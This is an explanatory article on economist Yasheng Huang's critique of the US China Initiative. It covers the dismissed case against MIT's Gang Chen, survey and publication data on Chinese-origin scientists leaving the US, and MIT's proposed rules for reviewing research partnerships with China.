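# Yasheng Huang on US–China decoupling, export controls and scientific collaboration

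## Who is Yasheng Huang, and how did he come to argue for scientific exchange with China?

Yasheng Huang is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies China. He argues that the United States harms its own science when it prosecutes, turns away or frightens scientists of Chinese origin. He accepts that China under Xi Jinping is different from the China American universities used to work with freely, and that policy had to change. But he wants the limits on joint research to be narrow and set with the help of people who understand the research.

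His argument is part of a wider debate over decoupling, which means deliberately cutting trade, technology, research or talent links between the United States and China. One tool of decoupling is the export control, a rule that bans sales of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or requires a license for them. The controls most often in the news cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. Much university work falls outside such rules because it is fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists intend to publish openly, rather than proprietary or classified work. This special treatment dates back to the Cold War. In October 1982, amid fears of Soviet access to American laboratories, a National Academies panel cleared universities of any significant responsibility for leaks. According to the China Research Center's *Scholars or Spies*, the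 panel concluded that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible.

Huang holds a chair in global economics and management at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and he has advised the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the OECD. In the title of his 2023 book, *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology, which he argues brought China success and may now bring its decline.

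Huang is critical of China's government under Xi Jinping. In ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*, an interview about the book, he said that Xi had reversed the reforms of Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after Mao. Xi abolished term limits and mandatory retirement for leaders, stopped treating economic growth as the Communist Party's first aim and turned away from cooperation with the West. Huang granted that inequality fell under Xi and that the poorest fifth of Chinese did better, but he saw no reason why this required so much centralised power. He said that if he had to bet on one source of future chaos in China, it would be the lack of rules for succession.

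He also criticises how the United States has engaged with China. In the same interview, he complained that Washington pressed Beijing on behalf of General Motors and Goldman Sachs but did little for Google or the *New York Times*. It could have insisted on reciprocity, for instance by asking for American institutes at Chinese universities with the same freedoms that China's Confucius Institutes had on American campuses. Asked about Xinjiang, he said, "I don't have a clear view on whether we should still engage". His case for scientific exchange rests mostly on what the United States would lose without it, rather than on a belief that contact will liberalise China.

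### The China Initiative

The policy Huang attacks most often is the China Initiative, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched at the US Justice Department on 1 November 2018. The department's *Attorney General Jeff Session's China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) lists ten goals, some of which concern foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains and unregistered agents of Chinese influence. The first goal was to identify priority cases of trade-secret theft and give investigators enough resources to pursue them. The second was to develop an enforcement strategy against "non-traditional collectors", people outside the intelligence services who gather technology for a foreign state. The fact sheet's examples included researchers in laboratories and universities, so the programme targeted academics from the start. Over the next three years, prosecutors changed the kind of offence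 they charged academics with.

The government had reasons to look at campuses. In a December 2021 account of the programme, The Wire China traced the worry to around 2009, when the FBI set up its first economic espionage unit. The unit's first conviction was of a Boeing employee who had hoarded secret plans for contacts at a Chinese state aircraft maker. At about the same time, China added a part-time option to Thousand Talents, its scheme for recruiting scientists from abroad, and many academics with free summers took it up. In October 2018, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that dozens of Chinese military and defence-industry scientists had used false credentials to study abroad.

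Most of the academic cases that followed, however, were about disclosure, and few were about theft. American funding agencies ask applicants to list certain outside jobs and sources of money, and prosecutors treated the omission of a Chinese appointment as grant fraud or a false statement. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine that MIT owns, published the fullest public count of the whole initiative. In December 2021 they found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. About 20 of all the defendants were academics based in the United States. Prosecutors had charged only one of these academics with stealing secrets, and by then four had pleaded guilty or been convicted.

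A low share of convictions does not prove that the charges were weak, because many cases were still open in December 2021 and defendants who stay in China never face an American jury. The share of defendants of Chinese heritage does not settle whether there was profiling either, since a programme aimed at the Chinese state will tend to find people with ties to China. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney in Massachusetts and a leading figure in the initiative, made this argument when he told *Science* that "unfortunately, a lot of our targets are going to be Han Chinese".

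Thomas (2021), in *Protests Growing Against Justice Department's China Initiative*, cites a 2018 review of economic espionage cases by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, which found that 22 percent of cases against people with Asian names ended without an espionage conviction, compared with 11 percent for people with Western names. The review predates the initiative, and a difference in the mix of cases could explain part of the gap. The Justice Department responded, Thomas reports, that it does not open investigations because of ethnicity, and that scientists who lie about who funds them do criminal damage to research. Judy Chu, a Democratic congresswoman from California, faulted the programme's design, saying it reversed the order of most investigations, which begin with a crime and then look for a suspect.

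The prosecutions had mixed results. An Ohio State University professor pleaded guilty to using more than $4 million in federal health grants to help China build expertise in rheumatology and immunology. But the first trial over undisclosed Chinese ties, against the University of Tennessee nanotechnologist Anming Hu, ended with a deadlocked jury in June 2021, and he was acquitted that September. The FBI agent on the case had admitted in court that he used Google Translate on a form to link Hu to the Chinese military.

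### The case against Gang Chen

The case at Huang's own university was against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer who works on nanotechnology and the conversion of heat into energy. Chen, a naturalised American citizen born in China, had taught at MIT since 2001. Officers detained him at Boston's Logan Airport in January 2020 when he returned from a visit to China, and federal agents arrested him on 14 January 2021.

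According to the Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Arrested and Charged with Grant Fraud*, prosecutors alleged that Chen had held a series of advisory posts with Chinese bodies since 2012, often for pay. They said he had served as an "overseas expert" at the request of the Chinese consulate in New York and had joined at least two talent programmes. They also said he had then applied for and won a Department of Energy grant, which he held from about 2017 to 2019, without telling the department about these ties. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *‘In the end, you’re treated like a spy,’ says MIT scientist*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, puts the Energy Department money at $2.7 million. Prosecutors further alleged that he had hidden from the tax authorities a Chinese bank account holding more than $10,000. Five days after the arrest, a grand jury indicted him on two counts of wire fraud,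 one of failing to report the account and one of making a false statement in a tax return. No count alleged that he had passed technology or secrets to anyone.

Much of the public argument was about a larger sum. Prosecutors said that Chen had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. His US federal grants over the same period also happened to total about $19 million, so people used the same figure for both.

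MIT's president, Rafael Reif, answered the SUSTech claim on 22 January in MIT's *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen* (2021). He said the money came from a 2018 agreement between SUSTech and MIT, which Chen's department ran and Chen directed on the MIT side. MIT was to receive $25 million over five years, of which $19 million was for joint research and teaching and $6 million was a gift towards building renovation and a graduate fellowship. It had so far received about half, and had spread it among several members of the mechanical engineering faculty. Reif would not discuss the criminal charges, but his letter seriously weakened the prosecution's case on this point because it attributed the most striking sum in the complaint to a university contract rather than to secret income for Chen.

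Within days of Chen's arrest, Yoel Fink, an MIT materials scientist who by his own estimate had spoken to him perhaps a dozen times, organised an open letter in his support. The MIT Faculty Newsletter's *Letter to Reif in support of Gang Chen* (2021) had about 170 signatures by 26 January, and the National Academies' *Case against U.S. Engineering Professor Gang Chen Is Dismissed* gives a later total of more than 200. Responding to the complaint claim by claim, the signatories wrote that recommending students for posts in China and reviewing proposals for a Chinese funding agency were routine duties that professors perform for many countries. They also pointed out that the CV anyone could download from MIT's website mentioned China 62 times, and that Chen's papers credited the Chinese funders he was accused of concealing. The letter's closing line, "we are all Gang Chen", became a slogan.

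The letter had gaps as a legal defence. It did not mention the bank account, and it said that there might be omissions on forms but that many innocent explanations existed. A public CV also does not excuse a false answer to a direct question. The outcome was likely to depend on what the Energy Department had asked Chen and whether his answer mattered to the department.

On 20 January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Chen at the government's request. Lelling had left office, so the decision to seek dismissal fell to the new US attorney, Rachael Rollins. In *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal*, Rollins (2022) cited new information about the "materiality" of the alleged omissions, meaning whether they could have affected the grant award, and said her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that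 the Energy Department had told prosecutors that Chen did not have to disclose the activities in question and that they would not have changed its funding decision. Rollins presented the dismissal as the result of continued investigation and admitted no misconduct. Even so, prosecutors could have discovered the flaw before the arrest by checking with the department, which had awarded the grant.

### Huang's part in the campaign

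Huang and Fink published an essay on the case in *MIT Technology Review*, and by the end of 2021 The Wire China was describing him as a vocal critic of the government's approach. Huang told The Wire China that there were real problems with disclosure and that somebody should correct them, which funding agencies and universities could do by administrative means. He said that whether people should go to jail was "a separate issue".

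In April 2021, three months after the arrest, he became the first president of the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF), a nonprofit that defends the civil rights of Asian American scholars and promotes open science. The forum's *AASF Founding Leaders Yasheng Huang and Kai Li to Receive Serica Initiative* (2026) names the Princeton computer scientist Kai Li as founding vice president and credits 15 other prominent scientists with helping to found the group. Huang was still president in late 2024, and Chen now sits on the board. Huang is therefore an advocate as well as an economist when he cites evidence of scientists' fears, and some of that evidence comes from his own organisation.

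During those months Huang also served on the MIT China Strategy Group, a small group of senior faculty and administrators whom Reif asked in early 2021 to work out how the institute should deal with Chinese partners. The group's report, *University Engagement with China*, lists nine members, one of whom served as the group's staff. The nuclear engineer Richard Lester and the political scientist Lily Tsai led the group. The report was joint work and its recommendations are not simply Huang's opinions, though people sometimes introduce him as its author.

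The Justice Department partly accepted the critics' case on 23 February 2022, when Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in a speech. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) maintained that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work and promised to be "relentless" against Beijing. But he conceded that grouping cases under a China label had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties, and that the grant cases could chill science. His division would now supervise such cases and weigh intent, materiality and the link to national or economic security before choosing between criminal charges and civil or administrative remedies. This was close to what Huang had asked for two months earlier, though Olsen kept prosecution as an option.

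Huang has since added an argument about fairness. At a Stanford panel in November 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship* (2024), he said that until about 2017 or 2018 both universities and the federal government had encouraged faculty to work with China, and had left the rules vague because nobody thought they mattered. He said that punishing people afterwards for what they did under the old policy amounted to applying a law retroactively. Taken literally, this is wrong, because fraud and false statements were crimes long before 2018. His argument is stronger as a complaint about fair warning, since scientists could hardly have known that the government would start treating a loosely enforced paperwork rule as a matter for the FBI. Chen's case is a good example, because the Energy Department reportedly had no such rule.

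Attempts to bring the initiative back have continued. A draft of the 2026 appropriations bill that funds the Justice Department contained language that could have re-established it, but Congress removed it before the bill became law on 23 January 2026. In *Chemistry World Features AASF & Board Member Professor Gang Chen* (2026), the Asian American Scholar Forum (AASF) claims much of the credit for itself and its allies, including more than 1,000 academics who had endorsed a letter of protest. The victory is limited because Sessions created the first China Initiative by his own order, without an act of Congress, and a later attorney general could do the same.

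## Did the China Initiative drive scientists away and slow American research, as Huang says?

Huang objects to the China Initiative on legal grounds, arguing that the government punished scientists for work it had once encouraged and targeted them partly by ethnicity. He also argues that the prosecutions frightened far more scientists than they directly affected, and that frightened scientists stop applying for federal grants, turn to privately funded research or leave the country.

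Fischer reported in *Has the Hunt for Chinese Spies Become a Witch Hunt?* (2021), an article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, that Huang called the initiative "toxic" and said it was driving talent away. At a Hoover Institution panel in November 2024, he supported the claim with figures from real research, but he overstated several of them.

### The two legal complaints

Huang's complaint about retroactive punishment goes back to the first months of his presidency of the Asian American Scholar Forum. The forum's *Statement for Congressional Roundtable* (2021) asked the Justice Department to set a cut-off date and not prosecute researchers over collaboration with China that took place before it. The statement advised against calling this an amnesty. It also noted that the National Science Foundation, a large federal funder of basic research, had kept an office in Beijing until February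 2018 to work with its Chinese counterpart. When the forum later surveyed Chinese-origin faculty, 80% of those who answered the question said their university had encouraged collaboration in China before 2018, and 3.4% said it still did. Those answers support Huang's account of an abrupt change in expectations.

The department's answer was partial. In the February 2022 speech that ended the initiative, Olsen said that voluntarily correcting earlier omissions and settling the matter with the funding agency would weigh against a criminal charge. This was much less than a cut-off date, and it did little for scientists already facing trial. *Discarding 'China Initiative' Label, DOJ Pledges Prosecutorial Restraint on Research Security* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that Olsen was "comfortable" with the pending cases going ahead.

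Huang's other legal complaint is about how investigators choose their suspects. At the Hoover Institution, he argued that Justice Department officials have no scientific training and cannot judge which collaborations are dangerous, so they fall back on a visible trait, the scientist's ethnic background. He offered this as the charitable explanation, saying that some people believe the department targets Chinese scientists on purpose, but that he thought ignorance was more likely.

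The department denies both versions. Olsen said it was concerned with the Chinese government and its agents, not with people of Chinese descent, and Ambrose reports that Olsen found no racial bias in its work. But Olsen had also described his review as forward-looking and said its main question was whether the initiative still suited the department's priorities. He did not present it as an audit of how agents had picked their targets. The department has also defended its willingness to drop cases. In Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021), a spokesman said prosecutors evaluate the merits of each case as they prepare for trial. This evaluation may spare a defendant a conviction, but it comes too late to affect who falls under suspicion.

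Huang's explanation fits the academic cases only loosely. Most of them turned on disclosure forms. In Gang Chen's case, prosecutors misunderstood a funding agency's rules, not his nanotechnology, so a physicist in their office would not necessarily have caught the mistake. Paid ties to Chinese institutions also gave agents a marker other than ethnicity, and led them to the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent. Settling whether ethnicity counted as well would require comparing how agents treated scientists of different backgrounds who had left the same things off their forms.

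### How frightened were the scientists?

Huang's main evidence of fear is a survey that his own organisation, the Asian American Scholar Forum, ran between December 2021 and March 2022. During those months the government dropped its case against Chen and ended the initiative. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, analysed the answers of 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the final version of the paper in 2023. The sociologist Yu Xie and the biostatistician Xihong Lin chair the forum's data and research committee, according to its *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023).

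Among the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, 42% were afraid of conducting research and 35% felt unwelcome in the United States. About 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had ever held a federal grant, 45% had considered not applying for more. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Huang told the Hoover audience that "nearly 80%" of Chinese American faculty had expressed fear about working and doing science in the United States. The nearest figure is the 72%, which combines the 51% who said they felt unsafe with the 21% who were unsure. The 42% comes from the question closest to his wording, which asked about fear of conducting research.

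Even these percentages may be too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole. The forum had no national list from which to draw a random sample, so it asked its 55 members and 11 Chinese American professional associations to pass the survey on, and nobody knows how many people received it. Xie and colleagues warn that scientists who felt harmed by the initiative were more likely to take part, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose and may have answered to suit it. Both would exaggerate the harm. If scientists who felt unsafe were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a sample in which 51% felt unsafe would come from a population in which about 34% did, which is still a large share but less than half the one Huang gave.

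Two surveys from 2021 offer a check, because their organisers recruited people differently. A University of Michigan team invited members of Asian and Chinese faculty associations at five universities. The University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, wrote to all the scientists with Chinese names whom they could identify at 83 universities. Xie and colleagues set the results beside their own:

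| | Scholar Forum | Michigan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,304 | 295 | 1,060 with Chinese surnames |
| Response rate | unknown | 32% | 6.8% for the whole survey |
| Safety | 51% feel unsafe, 21% unsure | 59% do not feel safe, 12% unsure | 51% fear US government surveillance |
| Federal grants | 34% of all respondents have considered avoiding them | 28% have considered avoiding them | 38% find funding harder to get because of their origin |
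| Leaving | 46% consider Asia, 47% other regions | 32% have thought about Asia, 26% about other Western countries | 42% say investigations affected their plans to stay |

The answers on safety are similar, so recruiting through the forum's network is unlikely to explain the reported fear by itself. The forum's figures on leaving are much higher than Michigan's. The Arizona team did not recruit through advocacy groups, but more than nine in ten of the people it contacted did not reply, so self-selection could have affected its results too.

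Describing the survey, Huang said that many newly graduated PhDs had told the forum that the United States was not their first choice for scientific work. He found this especially worrying because they had no history of grant applications or complicated foreign ties to worry about. The survey's published results do not support his claim. The survey was of faculty, and Xie and colleagues removed the five graduate students who had answered it. Their conclusion lists discouraged new PhDs among the initiative's effects, but they give no data from new PhDs. An earlier version of the claim appears as an anecdote in the Asian American Scholar Forum's 2021 statement, which mentions "star PhD graduates" who had told their advisers they would not consider American jobs. The survey's closest finding is that assistant professors were more likely than full professors to consider moving abroad.

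The survey is more helpful on why scientists avoid grants. Of the respondents who intended to avoid them, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which is the mechanism Huang describes. It is harder to show that they acted on this fear. Xie and colleagues cite a 28% fall in National Science Foundation applications from Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020, compared with 17% for all applicants, but most of that period came before the initiative. Huang also worries that scientists will move to private research, whose results often stay proprietary. The survey could not have detected such moves because it excluded people who worked in industry.

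Respondents also feared anti-Asian hate and violence, which 65% gave as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67% who cited government investigations. The pandemic had made such hostility more common, and 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the previous year. When Xie and colleagues controlled for these insults, respondents who were afraid of conducting research were still more likely to consider leaving.

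### How many left?

The same researchers also used scientific papers to estimate actual departures, which are better evidence than intentions. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database, for authors with common Chinese surnames whose first paper listed an American affiliation. They counted an author as having left for China once the author's papers listed a Chinese affiliation and no longer an American one. This method misses scientists who stopped publishing, for instance to join a company, and those who published their first paper in China and later moved to the United States.

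The PNAS version counts moves to all countries. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, gives 900 departures in 2010, 2,621 in 2021 and 19,955 over the whole period. It reports that departures rose by 75% after the initiative began but gives no base year. If the rise ended at 2,621, it would have started from about 1,500 a year. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. More than 1,000 of the people who left in 2021 were life scientists.

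A 75% rise sounds like a break with the past, but departures had been climbing quickly for years. The 2022 preprint of the study has a separate series for moves to China alone. Adding its four groups of fields together gives these totals:

| Year | Moves from the US to China | Rise over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 490 | 65% |
| 2015 | 715 | 46% |
| 2018 | 1,062 | 49% |
| 2021 | 1,490 | 40% |

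Xie and colleagues write that the trend accelerated after 2018. The yearly total did grow more in the three years after 2018 (by 428) than in the three years before (by 347), but the percentage growth slowed slightly. The timing is also hard to interpret, because growth fell to 4% in 2020, when the pandemic made moving difficult, and then jumped to 23% in 2021. Some of the people who left in 2021 had probably postponed a move they had already planned. The last year of such a series is also the least reliable, because an author whose 2021 papers list only a Chinese university counts as gone even if an American affiliation reappears in 2022.

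The best reason to take China's pull seriously is that scientists' moves there nearly tripled between 2010 and 2018, with almost all of the rise coming before the initiative existed. Chinese institutions offered fast-growing research budgets, high pay and prestige, and good colleagues and assistants, and many people must have found these offers attractive without being frightened into them. Huang gives these attractions little weight. At the Hoover Institution he called China's recruitment schemes a sign of weakness, because nobody would go without them, and said he had turned down offers himself since he might not be able to speak freely there. Fear can clearly tip some decisions. The forum's 2021 statement mentions two eminent scientists whom Chinese universities had tried to recruit for years and who accepted jobs only once the climate had worsened. But Yu Xie himself said, in Lo, *At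 least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*, that the drain of talent to China was already under way before the initiative and became more marked after it.

Huang also said that more scientists now leave the United States than arrive, citing data he did not identify. Xie and colleagues' counts do not include arrivals, so they cannot show this. A rough comparison suggests that the number of Chinese-origin scientists in America was still growing. In 2020, 5,730 students from China earned American doctorates in science and engineering, and in 2005–2015 about 87% of such graduates intended to stay. If that share had held, one year's graduates would have added about 5,000 scientists, nearly twice the number who left in 2021. The share may well have dropped since 2015, but it would have had to fall by almost half for departures to equal the number of graduates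 staying.

Both sets of departure figures end in 2021, so they cannot show whether the outflow eased after the department ended the initiative. Junming Huang of Princeton (not Yasheng Huang), who co-wrote the survey, told Physics World in *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that attitudes had taken a year to change after the initiative started and would take longer to change back.

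### Did research suffer?

For evidence on research output, Huang cited a paper he said he had reviewed for PNAS. He said American life scientists became roughly 8 to 11% less productive after the China Initiative began, with the largest declines among the most productive. He did not name the paper, but his description fits *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024).

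That study measures the effect of a different campaign, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder. On 20 August 2018, ten weeks before Sessions launched the China Initiative, the NIH director wrote to universities asking them to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the disclosed cases involved China. Criminal investigations were rare, but Mazzocco and Mei (2022), in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science*, report that at least 54 of the 189 scientists whose cases the NIH had raised with their institutions by 2020 lost their jobs.

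Jia and colleagues compared two groups of senior life scientists in the United States. The first had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and numbered 35,140. The second had published with partners in other foreign countries but not in China, and numbered 78,086. The researchers then looked at whether the gap between the groups changed after 2018, using a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is:

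ln(1 + Y) = β × (ties to China × after 2018) + scientist effect + year effect + controls + error

Y is the number of papers a scientist published in a given year, or the number of citations to those papers. The scientist effect removes lasting differences between individuals, such as talent or training, and the year effect removes anything that affected everyone equally. The year effect is needed because recent papers have had less time to be cited, so raw citation totals fell steeply in both groups. β measures the extra change among scientists with ties to China.

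With the controls in place, citations to all their papers fell by about 8 to 10.5% relative to the other group, which is close to Huang's range. But he described a loss of productivity among American life scientists in general, and the study measures how far one group fell behind another. The number of papers barely changed, falling in relative terms by 2 to 4% in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and by at most 2% across all publications. The drop in citations could mean that the work got worse or that other scientists became less willing to cite it, and Jia and colleagues cannot tell which. Huang is partly right about the most productive scientists. They lost more citations in absolute terms, but the less productive half lost a larger proportion.

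This study's year effect removes the pandemic's general disruption, but China's border closures may have hurt scientists with Chinese partners in particular. Jia and colleagues reply that the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and that leaving out papers about Covid doesn't change the result. They also found larger losses in fields that depend more on NIH money, which suggests that the investigations contributed, and in fields with more US–China collaboration, which border closures could explain just as well. On balance, the early start is the best evidence that politics caused some of the decline, but it doesn't show how much of the later decline came from the pandemic.

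Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the numbers. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them had nearly closed the lab. Others had avoided new projects with China because a reporting mistake could bring intense scrutiny, and so had given up equipment, students or whole lines of research. The few who felt little effect were not of Chinese heritage. These accounts support what Huang says about fear. To a degree, so does a statement from NIH director Monica Bertagnolli, quoted in *Pandora's Box*, acknowledging that government actions had the unintended effect of "creating a difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues.

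The finding fits less well with Huang's preference for administrative penalties, because the NIH investigations were largely administrative. The agency worked through universities, and the penalties were mostly suspended grants and lost jobs. The same scientists also faced the threat of prosecution from November 2018, so the study cannot show what administrative enforcement would have done alone. Still, a scientist who could lose a laboratory has good reason to be afraid even without the risk of prison. Moving cases out of the courts would help only if the rules were also clear and the penalties proportionate.

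### Would the losses matter?

Some China specialists doubt that departures hurt the United States as much as Huang fears. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on studies of a Chinese scheme for recruiting younger scientists from abroad. Scientists who accepted its offers typically ranked in the top 15% of their peers by output, while those who refused were in the top 10% and held more senior posts. Another study found that recruits published 30% less after they returned to China.

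They also argue that China may gain more from scientists who stay abroad. Their example is Gao Huajian, a specialist in mechanics and materials who spent about 40 years abroad, mostly at American universities, before joining Tsinghua University in January 2024. While abroad, he held Chinese appointments, trained over 20 researchers who went on to prominent careers in China, and in later years worked there for more than two months a year. He said he had long planned to return.

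The figures on talent weaken Huang's case less than the paper suggests. A scientist in the top 15% is a serious loss to an American university, whatever they later publish in Beijing. If output really falls by 30% after the move, China gains less than America loses and science as a whole loses, which is close to Huang's complaint about drugs that nobody will discover. On a larger scale, Jia and colleagues similarly found that the fields with the biggest citation losses also grew more slowly in both countries.

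Gao's career is a stronger objection, because it shows that keeping a scientist in America does not keep the knowledge there. That matters less for results a laboratory plans to publish, which will reach China anyway, than for unpublished methods and practical know-how, which spread mainly through people. Even so, Hannas and colleagues do not want to push such scientists out. They recommend better pay, faster citizenship for top talent, clear guidance on sharing data and technology, and an end to prosecution for "marginal infractions".

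## Which research with China would Huang restrict, and who should decide?

Huang agrees that some research with China carries real risks. At the Hoover Institution panel in November 2024, he said that Americans should not be naive, that China under Xi is a different country from what it was before, and that it was right to revise policy. He cited a central commission, headed by Xi, that China set up in 2017 to combine technology with military uses. Huang said China could have combined the two without a commission, but the commission made doing so one of the government's highest priorities.

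The concession rules out the simplest defence of open exchange, that Chinese partners are civilians with civilian aims. If the Chinese state wants civilian science for its army, an American professor cannot rely on a partner's good intentions. The MIT China Strategy Group, which included Huang, accepted this in 2022 when it wrote that academic cooperation for its own sake was "no longer sufficient".

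### Judging case by case

Huang would keep research open by default and decide on exceptions "case by case, field by field, product by product, and lab by lab". He complained that Washington works at a much more general level. He gave the example of a musician from China who used AI to generate music. A friend of Huang's, an orchestra conductor, had invited the musician to perform, but officers stopped him at the border. The story is second-hand, and the officers may have had other reasons, but it shows how much the label "AI" can cover. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist on the panel, similarly complained that the word "quantum" makes everybody in Washington think of national security.

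Huang wants the government to convene panels of scientists, technologists, China specialists and geopolitical thinkers to work through these questions and issue guidelines. He would trust them more than the Justice Department, which he thinks relies on ethnicity because it cannot judge the science.

He compares the rule to free speech. A democracy protects speech in general but can hold someone liable for shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, and whoever makes that judgement has to understand the specific act. By this analogy, anyone who wants a restriction has the burden of proof. The analogy is weaker on timing, because courts usually judge speech after they can see the harm, while a research panel would have to decide in advance, and a military use may appear only years later.

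Judging case by case also makes the rules harder to predict. Zhenan Bao, a chemical engineer at Stanford, told the same audience that scientists were confused about what the government allowed, and that she had no problem with clear rules. The survey by Huang's organisation supports her, since most of the scientists who planned to avoid federal grants feared making mistakes on forms. If a panel ruled on every project separately, scientists would not know whether their work was allowed until the panel met. Huang's panels would help most if they published guidelines for each field and examined only the doubtful projects individually. Huang did not explain who would decide if the scientists and the security experts disagreed.

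Steven Koonin, a former provost of Caltech, suggested from the audience that funding agencies should decide which research to restrict, and Bao agreed. Glenn Tiffert, a historian of modern China at Hoover, warned that this could put much of today's open research off limits. He said that agencies know the science well but may not understand the risks, while the FBI has the opposite problem. He added that government officials know things about the wider context that professors do not.

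Tiffert leads Stanford's part in SECURE, a $67 million National Science Foundation (NSF) programme to help universities judge these risks. Its staff plan to collect data on institutions, fields and individual laboratories so that researchers can make better decisions themselves. Huang wants something similar, but his panels would help write policy, whereas SECURE advises.

### What should stay open

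Huang defends a default that has been federal policy since 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, research that scientists intend to publish should generally stay open. In the rare cases where security has to come first, the government should classify the work and move it to closed facilities whose staff hold security clearances. The directive discourages categories between open and classified. Michelson defended it by name at the Hoover Institution and Bao agreed with him, while Huang defended the principle behind it.

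The MIT group, which included Huang, urged the government to keep to NSDD-189. It criticised agencies for increasingly using "controlled unclassified information", a label that restricts research without making it secret. Case-by-case review could bring back the same kind of category between open and secret research. To avoid this, the group wanted universities to choose their own partners carefully and the government to keep to classification and existing export controls.

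Huang draws a "sharp line" between universities such as MIT and Stanford, which publish their findings, and companies, which do proprietary research. He leaves it to companies to decide whether to work with Chinese firms. MIT does its classified research off campus at Lincoln Laboratory, which Huang cannot enter because he has no security clearance. For research on campus, he said, the question is how public knowledge can threaten national security. In practice the line is less sharp, because companies sponsor university research, join laboratory consortia and license inventions.

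He also separates partnerships with Chinese universities from work with Chinese students, postdocs and American-trained faculty. He would judge the partnerships case by case, but he objects to denying students visas or turning them away at the border. A visiting scholar in the audience with a government background replied that the United States approves more than 90% of visa applications, and that Chinese armed police outside American consulates already filter who can apply. Huang also worries about students who never apply because they expect trouble, and the approval rate doesn't count them.

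The MIT group took a similar view of students. It wrote that the government should vet people before they enter the country, and that those allowed in should be free to join any unclassified project unless export controls forbid it. But the group acknowledged that information can leak through people, since Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. It recommended that lab heads explain, partly in writing, what members may share outside the lab, and that MIT discipline anyone who reports to a foreign intelligence service. These rules may not be enough to protect a student whose family in China is under pressure.

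### How MIT would review a project

The MIT report is more detailed than anything Huang said at the Hoover Institution, though he was one of eight authors. Besides espionage, the group worried that Chinese authorities might seize intellectual property, interfere with academic work on Chinese campuses or pressure Chinese scholars abroad. It thought that China had learned much from American universities openly, through classes, papers and joint work, and little through illegal transfers. It based the second point on the small number of known cases, which is weak evidence because successful theft may never be discovered. The group noted that the government had published no estimate of the problem's size.

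It recommended different treatment for different ties:

| Proposed tie | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research with a Chinese defence university, a military institute or a defence laboratory at a civilian university | Refuse |
| A company that works for Chinese intelligence or supplies the armed forces with military products | Refuse |
| A company credibly linked to the suppression of human rights in China | Refuse |
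| A postdoc or visiting researcher currently employed by a Chinese military body or defence university | Do not appoint |
| Research with a state-owned company | Review more strictly, with no automatic refusal |
| Other formal projects with Chinese partners | Elevated-risk review |
| Informal exchanges with no contract or money | No formal review, but researchers should seek advice |

The group said MIT should turn down research that might help a foreign government use advanced technology against the United States or abuse its own people, whoever the partner is. MIT should also reject attempts to restrict publication or to exclude its staff and students because of their nationality or ethnicity.

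The elevated-risk review dates from 2019 and covers all formal proposals involving China, Russia or Saudi Arabia. The group recommended that the lead researcher first answer whether the results will be publishable, who pays, who controls the data, and whether both sides bring real expertise. Committees of faculty and administrators then work with the researcher and consult country experts. They always ask about the risks of *not* doing the project. MIT has rejected some proposals, approved many and attached conditions to others, but the group gave no numbers. Three senior administrators handle the hardest cases, so scientists do not always have the final say even at MIT.

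To illustrate the procedure, suppose an MIT computer scientist wants to work with a laboratory at a civilian Chinese university on software that follows a moving object from one camera to the next. The laboratory offers thousands of hours of street footage, and a Chinese camera maker offers to pay for the project.

If the laboratory is one of China's designated defence laboratories, MIT should refuse, even though the university it belongs to is civilian. If it is not, the reviewers would still have to examine the camera maker, and credible evidence that its products help the police suppress human rights in Xinjiang would disqualify it. The footage is also a problem because it shows people who never agreed to take part, and the group warned against biometric data that falls short of MIT's consent standards. The computer scientist would also have to explain what the Chinese laboratory adds,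 although the benefit need not be unique to China.

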